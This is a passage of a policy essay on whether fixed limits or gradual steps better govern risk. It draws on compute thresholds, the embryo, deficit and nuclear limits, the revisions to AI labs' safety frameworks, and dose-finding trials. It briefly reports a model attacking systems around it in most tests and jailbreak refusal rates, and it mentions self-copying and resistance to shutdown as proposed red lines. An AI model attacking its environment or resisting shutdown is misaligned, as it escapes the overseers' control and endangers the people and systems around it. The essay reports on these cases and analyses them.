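The blogger Scott Alexander applied this to slippery slopes in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. In his example, Gandhi refuses $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Someone then offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He might sensibly take five of these and stop at 95% of his original pacifism. But by the sixth pill, the decision belongs to a Gandhi who cares a little less about pacifism. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5% more murderous, he will eventually take all the pills.

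To illustrate what a limit would be worth to the original Gandhi, suppose he counts each $1 million as one unit of good, since he can give it to charity, and the harm from taking n pills as n²/10 units.

| Pills taken | Good done with the money | Harm | Net value to the original Gandhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
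| 20 | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

Suppose each later Gandhi uses the same formula but counts pills from his current state. The next pill then always does 1 unit of good and 0.1 units of harm, so he always takes it and ends up at the bottom of the table.

If the original Gandhi can bind himself to stop at five pills, he is 902.5 units better off than if he can't. Putting the limit at four or six instead would leave him 0.1 units worse off. Any limit from one to nine is better for him than refusing the first pill, and far better than having no limit. He therefore has an excellent reason to set a limit, even though its exact position is nearly arbitrary.

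He still has to keep to the limit, and 95%-Gandhi would like to move it. Alexander suggests that the original Gandhi swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. Alexander's other example is a man playing a computer game who has work in the morning. At midnight, ten more minutes of play always seems better than stopping. But if he has committed to stopping at midnight, he can see the choice as between stopping now and probably playing all night. Committing to 12:10 would be harder, because he'd have no answer when he asked himself why not 12:20.

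A fixed limit can also help people who disagree. Alexander imagines a country with 51 small religions, each with 1% of the population, and 49% atheists who hate religion. The believers can outvote the atheists if they stay together. But if they let the government ban three sects that nobody likes, the remaining 48% are a minority and the atheists can ban the rest. Even if the believers can't agree on which religions deserve protection, they can agree that the government may not ban any of them.

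This argument supports having some line, but it doesn't establish that any particular line is well placed. A limit of 20 pills would be just as easy to remember and would leave Gandhi worse off than refusing them all. If the payments office has a hidden threshold, a memorable limit on the wrong side of it is useless. Exceptions also don't always lead to collapse. Alexander points out that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without much trouble, perhaps because the exception has become a line that people recognise.

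### What a precise line costs

A limit can be worth having even if it is expensive. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose practical meaning officials decide before people act, from standards, whose practical meaning a court decides afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. A good rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more each time somebody applies it, so rules suit situations that come up often. Suppose it would cost the payments manager $20,000 to work out a sensible ceiling, and $5 a payment to have a clerk judge whether each one looks risky. The ceiling becomes cheaper after 4,000 payments.

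A simple rule also restricts some safe actions and allows some unsafe ones. The speed limit forbids an alert driver to do 60 on an empty road and allows a tired one to do 54 in fog. Under a $10,000 ceiling, an employee has to sign for the office's $50,000 quarterly rent even though it always goes to the same landlord, while a forged $9,900 invoice goes through without a signature.

Kaplow separates how simple a law is from when officials give it content. The manager could write a longer rule in advance that exempts the rent and requires a signature for the first payment to any new bank account. This would lead to fewer mistakes. But the more exceptions a rule has, the easier it is to argue for another, so it becomes a weaker focal point. Gandhi's friend can easily enforce a limit of five pills, but would struggle to enforce one that varied with the merits of the charity.

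A standard also has a less obvious drawback, which is that it depends on someone judging well when each decision comes up. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command planted among their requests. Someone who fears that sort of inattention may accept a fixed limit, even if it requires a few pointless signatures for rent payments.

### Counting operations

The best-known precise limits in AI law are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its limit at 10²⁶ operations and applies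 its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Neither law forbids developers to exceed its compute threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that such a threshold should work as a filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. Officials can then use what they learn to help decide which precautions to require. Mistakes do much less harm with a filter than with a ban, since a harmless model above the threshold leads to some unnecessary testing and paperwork. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer above it may argue that its model exceptionally poses none. In Kaplow's terms, the EU applies a simple rule first and then a standard.

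Compute has advantages as a basis for a fixed limit. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, outsiders can partly check it, and a high threshold spares small companies because large training runs are expensive. But a fixed number goes out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. After two years at that rate, a system that once needed 10²⁵ operations would need about an eighth as many, or 1.3 × 10²⁴, which is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A system that once needed 10²⁶ operations would fall below the threshold in just over two years.

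Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission with the same main title as Heim and Koessler's paper, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that these runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. After two years at that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run is 16 to 25 times too low to single out the largest runs.

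Whether to raise or lower the line therefore depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to catch every model as capable as those that first crossed it should lower it to 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. Erben and colleagues would rather have the Commission examine the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they recommend raising the line to 10²⁶. The two proposed lines differ by a factor of about 90. They worry that the regulator could not handle every model above 10²⁵, and their forecasts of how many would exceed it at dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. If the Commission can examine 20 models properly and 200 qualify, it has to skip 180 or examine them all superficially.

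Raising the threshold tenfold would help only briefly. If the largest runs keep growing at the same rate, they will be ten times bigger in about a year and a half, and the new threshold will be as low relative to them as the old one is now. Erben and colleagues consider tying the threshold to the largest known run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute, so that it rises automatically. But this would make planning harder for developers and let leading companies influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose, and it would still miss improvements in efficiency. They recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year in their summary, but lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert office in the body of the study.

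The limit is also less precise than it looks. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, a simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations and a more detailed one gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Estimates based on the hardware can differ from those based on the model's design by up to a factor of two when some information is missing. Developers can also improve a finished model with relatively little further training, or by letting it use more compute on each answer. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of training compute encourages developers to find designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

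For more than a year, European officials have discussed changing the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect on July 27 left the duties on general-purpose models in place, as Mondaq's *EU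 AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains, and the published text of Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

Other proposals would rely less on compute. The think tank CERRE (2025) objects that one-dimensional thresholds abandon technological neutrality, under which the Act originally defined AI systems by their context rather than by how developers build them. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) published six expert reports on how to classify models. One proposes counting a model's reach as well as its capability, since a mediocre model that many people use can also do widespread harm. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, counting reach could bring more developers under the rules and would require regulators who can monitor harms such as bias and misinformation.

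All these lines classify models, but none limits what people let a model do. The payments office could hand every step, from drafting invoices to choosing suppliers, to a model trained with well under 10²⁵ operations.

### Three lines outside AI

Compute thresholds are too new to show whether people keep to a fixed limit under pressure, so it is worth looking at older ones.

In 1984, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks out the future body's axis, appears at about that time. After this, an embryo can rarely split into twins, so the committee could treat it as the start of an individual's development. The nervous system has not yet begun to form. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested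 17 days, when early neural development begins. Warnock wanted a number of days because it left less room for argument than a stage of development. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted the same one.

For decades the 14-day limit did not restrict scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive for nearly that long. In 2016, two teams kept them alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited work. In its new guidelines, the society called for public discussion and allowed longer experiments only where they were legal and had public support. In 2024, Britain's fertility regulator recommended extending the limit to 28 days, but only Parliament can change it, and it is still 14 days. Scientists have also grown structures from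 stem cells that resemble embryos of about two weeks. The British limit was not written to cover these structures.

The European Union's deficit limit fared much worse. Guy Abeille, a former French budget official, has said that he and a colleague came up with 3% of GDP in less than an hour in 1981, because President Mitterrand wanted a simple rule to hold off ministers who asked for money. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 applied the figure to the whole union. Economists justified it by showing that if a country's debt is 60% of GDP and its economy grows by 5% a year before inflation is taken out, a deficit of 3% keeps the debt at 60%, because 5% of 60 is 3. If growth falls to 2%, the same deficit lets the debt climb towards 150%. As with compute, the number stayed the same while the conditions that justified it changed.

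The ifo Institute in Munich counted 165 breaches of the EU's deficit limit between 1995 and 2015, or roughly a third of member states' annual budget results. A recession excused only 51 of them. In 2003, when France and Germany were both over the limit, the other finance ministers suspended the procedure against them. The EU suspended its fiscal limits from 2020 to 2023 because of the pandemic and then the energy crisis, and since 2025 it has let governments exceed them to spend more on defence. It has never fined a country for running too large a deficit.

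Even so, Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender of the International Monetary Fund found in 2018 that the limit pulled deficits towards 3%, making both very large deficits and surpluses less common. A limit can curb the worst excesses and still encourage everyone else to move closer to it, so the payments vendor might start splitting its invoices into bills of $9,900.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. No treaty that the nuclear powers accept forbids it, and physically this limit is as arbitrary as the other two. The smallest American warhead of the 1960s exploded with the force of 10 to 20 tons of TNT, and the largest conventional bomb the United States has since used in combat explodes with the force of about 11 tons. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons like any other munition. Schelling thought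 that "no nuclear weapons" worked as a limit because it was simple, whereas "only small ones" would have left enemies guessing about how small, where and against whom.

Some scholars credit a moral taboo for the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945, but the evidence that the public shares this taboo is weak. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, close to 60% of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike that would kill two million civilians in an Iranian city if it spared 20,000 American soldiers. Fear of retaliation is a simpler explanation. The number of false alarms and near misses suggests that luck also helped.

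### Why some lines held

| Limit | Can others see a breach? | Who can punish it? | What does crossing it gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Inspectors can, and so can readers of published research | A regulator and the courts | Nothing until about 2016, more since |
| 3% deficit | Yes, but months late, and governments can disguise it | Other governments, many with deficits of their own | Votes and public services, especially in a slump |
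| No nuclear use | Immediately | Other nuclear powers, and allies who may withdraw | Little in most wars so far |

Visibility helps but can't be enough, because the French deficit was public knowledge. How soon people see a breach also matters. The figure for Greece's 2009 deficit rose from a forecast of 3.7% of GDP to more than 15% as statisticians corrected it, and by then Greece's creditors were already in trouble.

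Who enforced the limits probably mattered more. British embryo researchers need a licence from an authority that does no embryo research itself. Finance ministers vote on each other's penalties and may want leniency themselves the next year. An AI company that sets its own safety limits is even less independent, since it judges its own breaches. The EU's compute threshold now has an outside enforcer, at least on paper. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Researchers and civil-society groups urged it to use these powers early, arguing that the rules will lose credibility if it never imposes a penalty. But the American president had just threatened the EU over a fine on Google, so imposing penalties may also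 harm the EU.

How much people gain by crossing a limit may matter most to whether it lasts, and the embryo limit gives the best evidence for this. Its wording, visibility and enforcer stayed the same for decades, but in 2016 scientists suddenly became able to use a longer period. By 2021 their own international society had dropped its prohibition. Similarly, advisers to the American government concluded in the 1960s that nuclear weapons would be of little military use in Vietnam and might invite attacks on American forces. Nobody knows whether the nuclear limit would survive a war that one bomb would clearly win.

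This weakens the case for fixed limits on AI, because the gain from delegating more can be large and grows as the systems improve. A limit may look secure for years because the technology isn't yet good enough to make anyone want to cross it. Supporters can reply that the 14-day limit is still law ten years after it began to restrict research, and that people are trying to change it through reports, consultations and Parliament. Nobody is waiving it for a single laboratory with a promising experiment. The payments board could likewise review its ceiling every January and refuse to discuss it when a $12,000 bill arrives.

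Three famous cases are too few to separate these causes properly, and they are a biased sample. People remember the nuclear line because it held through crises, and the 3% limit because governments broke it publicly. They mostly forget limits that failed early. In 1899, the powers meeting at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, but when they renewed the ban in 1907, several of the strongest refused to join. By 1911, Italian airmen were dropping bombs on Libya. People also overlook limits that nobody has wanted to cross, whose perfect records prove nothing because they were never tested. To estimate how long fixed limits usually last, someone would have to list them on the day they were set and follow all of them, as ifo did with each government's deficit.

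## How AI developers' own fixed limits have fared

Some AI companies publish limits on their own work and record later changes to the wording, so outsiders can track these limits from the start. Each company judged its own compliance and could rewrite its limits.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modelled on those laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Each level required certain safeguards. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment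 of new models".

Anthropic designed the policy to make the pause almost automatic. It would test a model every three months and whenever the model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. The tests would give a warning with a sixfold margin before the real danger, so that a model could not pass from safe to dangerous between two tests. If a model set off the warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

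Under a footnote in the policy, Anthropic might lower a model's level if the world's defences improved, but not because other companies' models were just as dangerous. The policy described only one substantial loosening, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would consult governments first.

The company had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the company's announcements give reasons for the changes, including these:

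| Version | What Anthropic loosened | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three, and no fixed sixfold margin | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones, and nobody could measure the margin reliably |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affect the risk |
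| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | A company that pauses alone may make the world less safe |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A narrower threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | The old wording could count AI help that only offsets a slowdown |

The changes up to May 2025 resemble the payments manager's steps, since each was modest and had a decent reason. For example, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then doubled the interval between tests. This sensibly allowed more time for better tests, but it also made the company's limit easier to keep.

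Anthropic also softened the wording of the pause in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The 2023 version required training to stop until the safeguards were ready. The May 2025 version covered the case where a model needed Level 3 safeguards before the company could supply them, and committed the company to act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

Some changes tightened the policy. Version 2.0 added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports.

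### Version 3.0

Dropping the promise to pause was a large step, and Anthropic presented it as one. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its thresholds had turned out ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but developers have released more powerful models by the time such studies finish. The second was that governments had done little and the political climate had turned against regulation. The third was that the higher levels might require safeguards no company could build alone. The research organisation RAND describes security that could stop the most capable states as "currently not possible".

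Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the safeguards for the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It said this would undermine the spirit of the policy, and openly changed the promise instead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be correct, but the policy concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". The argument also comes close to what the 2023 footnote had ruled out, which was using other companies' behaviour to excuse a dangerous model. Anthropic's obligations now depend partly on that behaviour.

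Scientists began to challenge the 14-day embryo limit once they could cross it, and the timing of Anthropic's policy change was similar. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Version 3.0 of the policy followed two weeks later. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. Changing the policy early was more honest than waiting to be caught out, but it also meant that the hardest part of the promise was never tested.

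Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier has good safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It can also pause at other times, as it did with some of its training in the summer of 2026.

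The July 2026 change to the research threshold may matter a great deal, though it looks technical. Suppose AI research would slow to half its usual pace without help from AI, but keeps its usual pace with that help. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, which arguably met the threshold in version 3.1. It does not meet the threshold in version 3.4, because the overall pace has not risen. Anthropic defends the change by saying that such a trend may continue without accelerating. Version 3.1 also used this threshold to define a highly capable model, so the change probably narrows the promises to delay as well.

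Critics disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company think it did. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, written while the pledge was in force, had argued that the policy never strictly required Anthropic to pause and that the company was unlikely to do so. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

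The text supports the company up to a point, because the policy had always said that the board could amend it, which the board could do whenever it found the reasons good enough. But people also relied on what employees said about the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version from inside Anthropic, acknowledges that readers could easily have taken the old one for a binding commitment, like that of Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast and ordered his crew to ignore him if he asked to be untied. It accepts that the company was responsible for this impression. A commenter replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding in this way.

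### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) scored models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk, both before and after the company added safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reworded the rules for the top of the scale. For cybersecurity, they changed as follows:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One way to count as Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software, without human help | Does so in many well-protected critical systems |
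| Further development | Only if the risk after safeguards is high or lower | Halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is medium or lower | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

The first change made the threshold easier to reach, so the revision tightened the framework in one respect. But release now depends on a judgement rather than a score, which in Kaplow's terms is a move from a rule towards a standard. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient. Senior management may accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) state their objection in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. *OpenAI rewrote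 its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions make the clause easy to defend, but if several companies adopt similar clauses, a single careless release could give all of them grounds to loosen their limits.

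The Critical threshold was first tested in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra was at that level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Work that met them could continue.

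OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. In one test, Astra had taken over a computer through a well-protected browser, using previously unknown flaws. In another, it found two unknown flaws while building attacks on known ones. OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient and began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity work, which OpenAI at first reserved for a small group of testers.

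OpenAI's own tests support part of this decision. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still succeeded against Astra, though other safeguards might have stopped it. In other tests, inspired by the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave both models very hard or impossible tasks and left the surrounding systems open to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also accepted some disruption for its customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

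The limit therefore had some effect, since OpenAI delayed a valuable product and strengthened its safeguards. It is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the limit. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency to both Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face breach, so the delay might have been shorter without the breach. OpenAI also decided much of what a Critical model required when it already had one and wanted to release it, which gave it a strong reason to set requirements that the model could meet.

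OpenAI did not invoke the clause about competitors, and justified the release by its safeguards alone. The 2023 rule probably would not have allowed the release, at least of the testers' version. Under that rule, a model had to score medium or lower with its safeguards in place before OpenAI could release it outside the company, and the testers were getting the abilities that had led to Astra's Critical rating.

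### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

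The pledge affected Google's business at first. In October 2018, the company dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. In December 2022, Google and three other companies won shares of the replacement contract, worth up to $9 billion in total. Google had not changed the pledge in the meantime. It could argue that storing data for an army is not building a weapon, and that each such contract was consistent with the pledge.

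On February 4, 2025, Google removed the whole list. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and senior executive James Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. The removal was a smaller step than it appeared, because the company had been getting closer to military customers for years.

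The people who had forced Google to adopt the limit were also less able to defend it. In April 2024, the company fired about 50 employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Like the clerks in the payments office, the fired employees were among those most likely to object to the next step.

### Two restrictions that Anthropic kept

In the week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to drop two other limits. It had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, under terms that barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without a person involved. The department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its officials said they had no interest in either use, but that a private company should not decide what the military may lawfully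 do.

On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic published version 3.0, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. The department threatened to cancel the contract and declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. It also raised the possibility of using a Cold War law on defence production to compel the company.

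Amodei refused on February 26. He argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence, so his second objection was conditional. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Within hours, OpenAI reached an agreement with the department that allowed use for all lawful purposes, but said its contract and technical safeguards ruled out similar abuses.

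Anthropic sued in March and told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. A federal judge in California blocked the measures on March 26, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate version of the label. Anthropic had kept both restrictions, and the appeals court's decision left it shut out of Pentagon contracts while the litigation continued.

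This is good evidence that a company can keep to its own limits under heavy pressure, but weaker evidence that such limits protect anyone, because the department found another supplier the same day.

### Why the promise went and the restrictions stayed

Competition is the most obvious explanation for the limits that companies dropped. Google cited it, and according to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But Anthropic also faced competition over the Pentagon contract, where it kept its limits and lost the work to its main rival. It may have held firm there because it could lose a large customer and still build the most advanced models, whereas a long pause might have left it behind for good.

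Bad specification partly explains what happened to Anthropic's promise to pause. Applying its thresholds required measuring what a model could do, and the company's tests were inconclusive. The two restrictions on the Pentagon concerned what a customer did with the model. "Mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous" also have unclear boundaries, but it was clear without testing the model that a contract allowing every lawful use would remove both restrictions.

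Yet ambiguity alone did not force Anthropic to give up the promise. When it was unsure whether its models had reached Level 3, it applied the safeguards anyway and found the burden reasonable. It could have done the same in doubtful cases at higher levels, but it might then have needed safeguards it couldn't build, and so have had to stop. Google also dropped its pledge, which had no threshold to measure, and this is further evidence against ambiguity as the explanation.

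Companies also say they revise limits because of what they have learned. This is plausible for the testing interval, because Anthropic had tested every three months for a year and had seen the work suffer. But it had no comparable experience of pausing alone while competitors went ahead, so that part of version 3.0 rests on a prediction, which may be right. Similarly, OpenAI's clause about competitors prepares for an event that OpenAI did not claim had happened.

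The developers could make each of these changes easily because no outside body enforced the limits. Anthropic needed only its board's approval, after consulting a trust it had set up, and Google only had to publish a new web page. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. This makes quiet breaches riskier, but developers may still rewrite the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons.

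But an enforcer does not always push towards caution. In the Pentagon dispute, the outside body with the most power over Anthropic was trying to remove the limit. Competition and the lack of an enforcer seem to be the main reasons that limits gave way, while vague thresholds gave developers a respectable justification. A handful of cases cannot settle the question, particularly since much of the evidence about the companies' motives comes from the companies themselves.

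### A call for governments to draw the lines

If companies cannot be trusted to keep their own limits, governments might set limits for everyone, which would also remove each company's fear of pausing alone. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, 2025. Its more than 200 prominent signatories included former heads of state, Nobel laureates and employees of leading AI companies.

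The call leaves the choice of limits to governments but suggests some candidates. A few concern what people do with AI, such as giving it control of nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern what the systems can do, such as copying themselves without permission or resisting attempts to shut them down. Anthropic's experience suggests that governments could write the first kind more easily. They would have the same trouble with measurement when writing the second kind, and would also have to agree on the tests with other countries.

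Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026, an international AI summit in New Delhi produced voluntary commitments but no prohibitions. By early October 2026, less than three months before the deadline, governments had announced no agreement of the kind demanded in the call.

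## Small steps combined with limits set in advance

People can proceed in small steps and still set some limits in advance. When doctors first test a cancer drug in people, they raise the dose gradually, but they decide before treating the first patient which results will make them stop. The long record of these trials shows what this combination can achieve and how it can fail.

### Three patients at a time

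These trials look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. In the most common method, the 3+3 design, doctors give a low dose to three patients and watch for serious reactions during the first cycle of treatment, which usually lasts about four weeks. If nobody reacts, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one patient reacts, three more get the same dose, and the doctors raise the dose only if none of those three reacts. Otherwise the trial stops.

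Let r be the true chance that a patient reacts badly to a dose. The chance that the doctors go on to a higher one is

(1 − r)³ + 3r(1 − r)² × (1 − r)³.

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients reacts. The second is the chance that exactly one reacts and none of the next three does. If r is 0.3, the sum is 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343, or about 49%. It is about 91% if r is 0.1 and 17% if r is 0.5.

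A rule can approve a dose 17% of the time when it harms half the patients, because results from a handful of patients give little information about its risk. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, calculate that one reaction among three patients is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.8% to 90.6%. The protection comes mostly from repeating the check. If three successive doses harm 10%, 30% and 50% of patients, the chance of approving all three is 0.91 × 0.49 × 0.17, or about 8%. A trial that started at the third dose would approve it about twice as often.

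Doctors also tend to use smaller percentage increases as the dose rises. In a traditional schedule, the first increase doubles the dose, the next three add 67%, 50% and 40%, and all later ones add 33%. At that pace, the payments manager would have needed 14 steps to raise her ceiling from $500 to $50,000, instead of the two she took.

### Reactions that come too late

The 3+3 rule counts only reactions in the first cycle. This suited older chemotherapy drugs, which usually did their harm quickly, but many newer drugs act more slowly. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* describes 576 melanoma patients who took nivolumab, a drug that works through the immune system. Skin reactions began after a median of 5 weeks and kidney reactions after a median of 15. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Yin,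 Mander and colleagues, 2024) cites trials of another cancer drug, bortezomib, in which 54% of the serious reactions came after the first cycle.

If the same share of reactions came too late for a 3+3 trial to count, a dose that harmed half the patients would seem to harm only 23% of them.

| True rate of serious reactions | Chance of going on, if all show in time | Chance of going on, if 54% come late |
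|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 98% |
| 30% | 49% | 84% |
| 50% | 17% | 64% |
| All three doses in turn | 8% | 53% |

The doctors could follow the rule perfectly and still be more likely than not to go beyond a dose that harms half their patients.

One solution is to wait before raising the dose. *Tolerogenic dendritic cell-based treatment for multiple sclerosis (MS)*, a plan for two trials, allows an increase only after doctors have followed everyone in the group for at least three months and an independent safety board is satisfied. Waiting is slow, so a method called TITE-CRM lets new patients join while doctors are still watching the earlier ones. It estimates the risk of each dose from all the results so far, giving more weight to patients who have been watched for longer. In the usual version, someone who has gone 6 weeks of a 12-week period without a reaction counts as half a patient.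 One such trial, of a treatment for pancreatic cancer, took 75 weeks. Yin and colleagues calculate that it would have taken 162 weeks if doctors had waited for complete results each time.

Counting a patient as half after six weeks without a reaction is correct only if a reaction is equally likely in every week. If most reactions come near the end, that patient should count for much less than half. As in Liski and Salanié's model, people have to know roughly how long harm takes to appear before they can learn anything from its absence.

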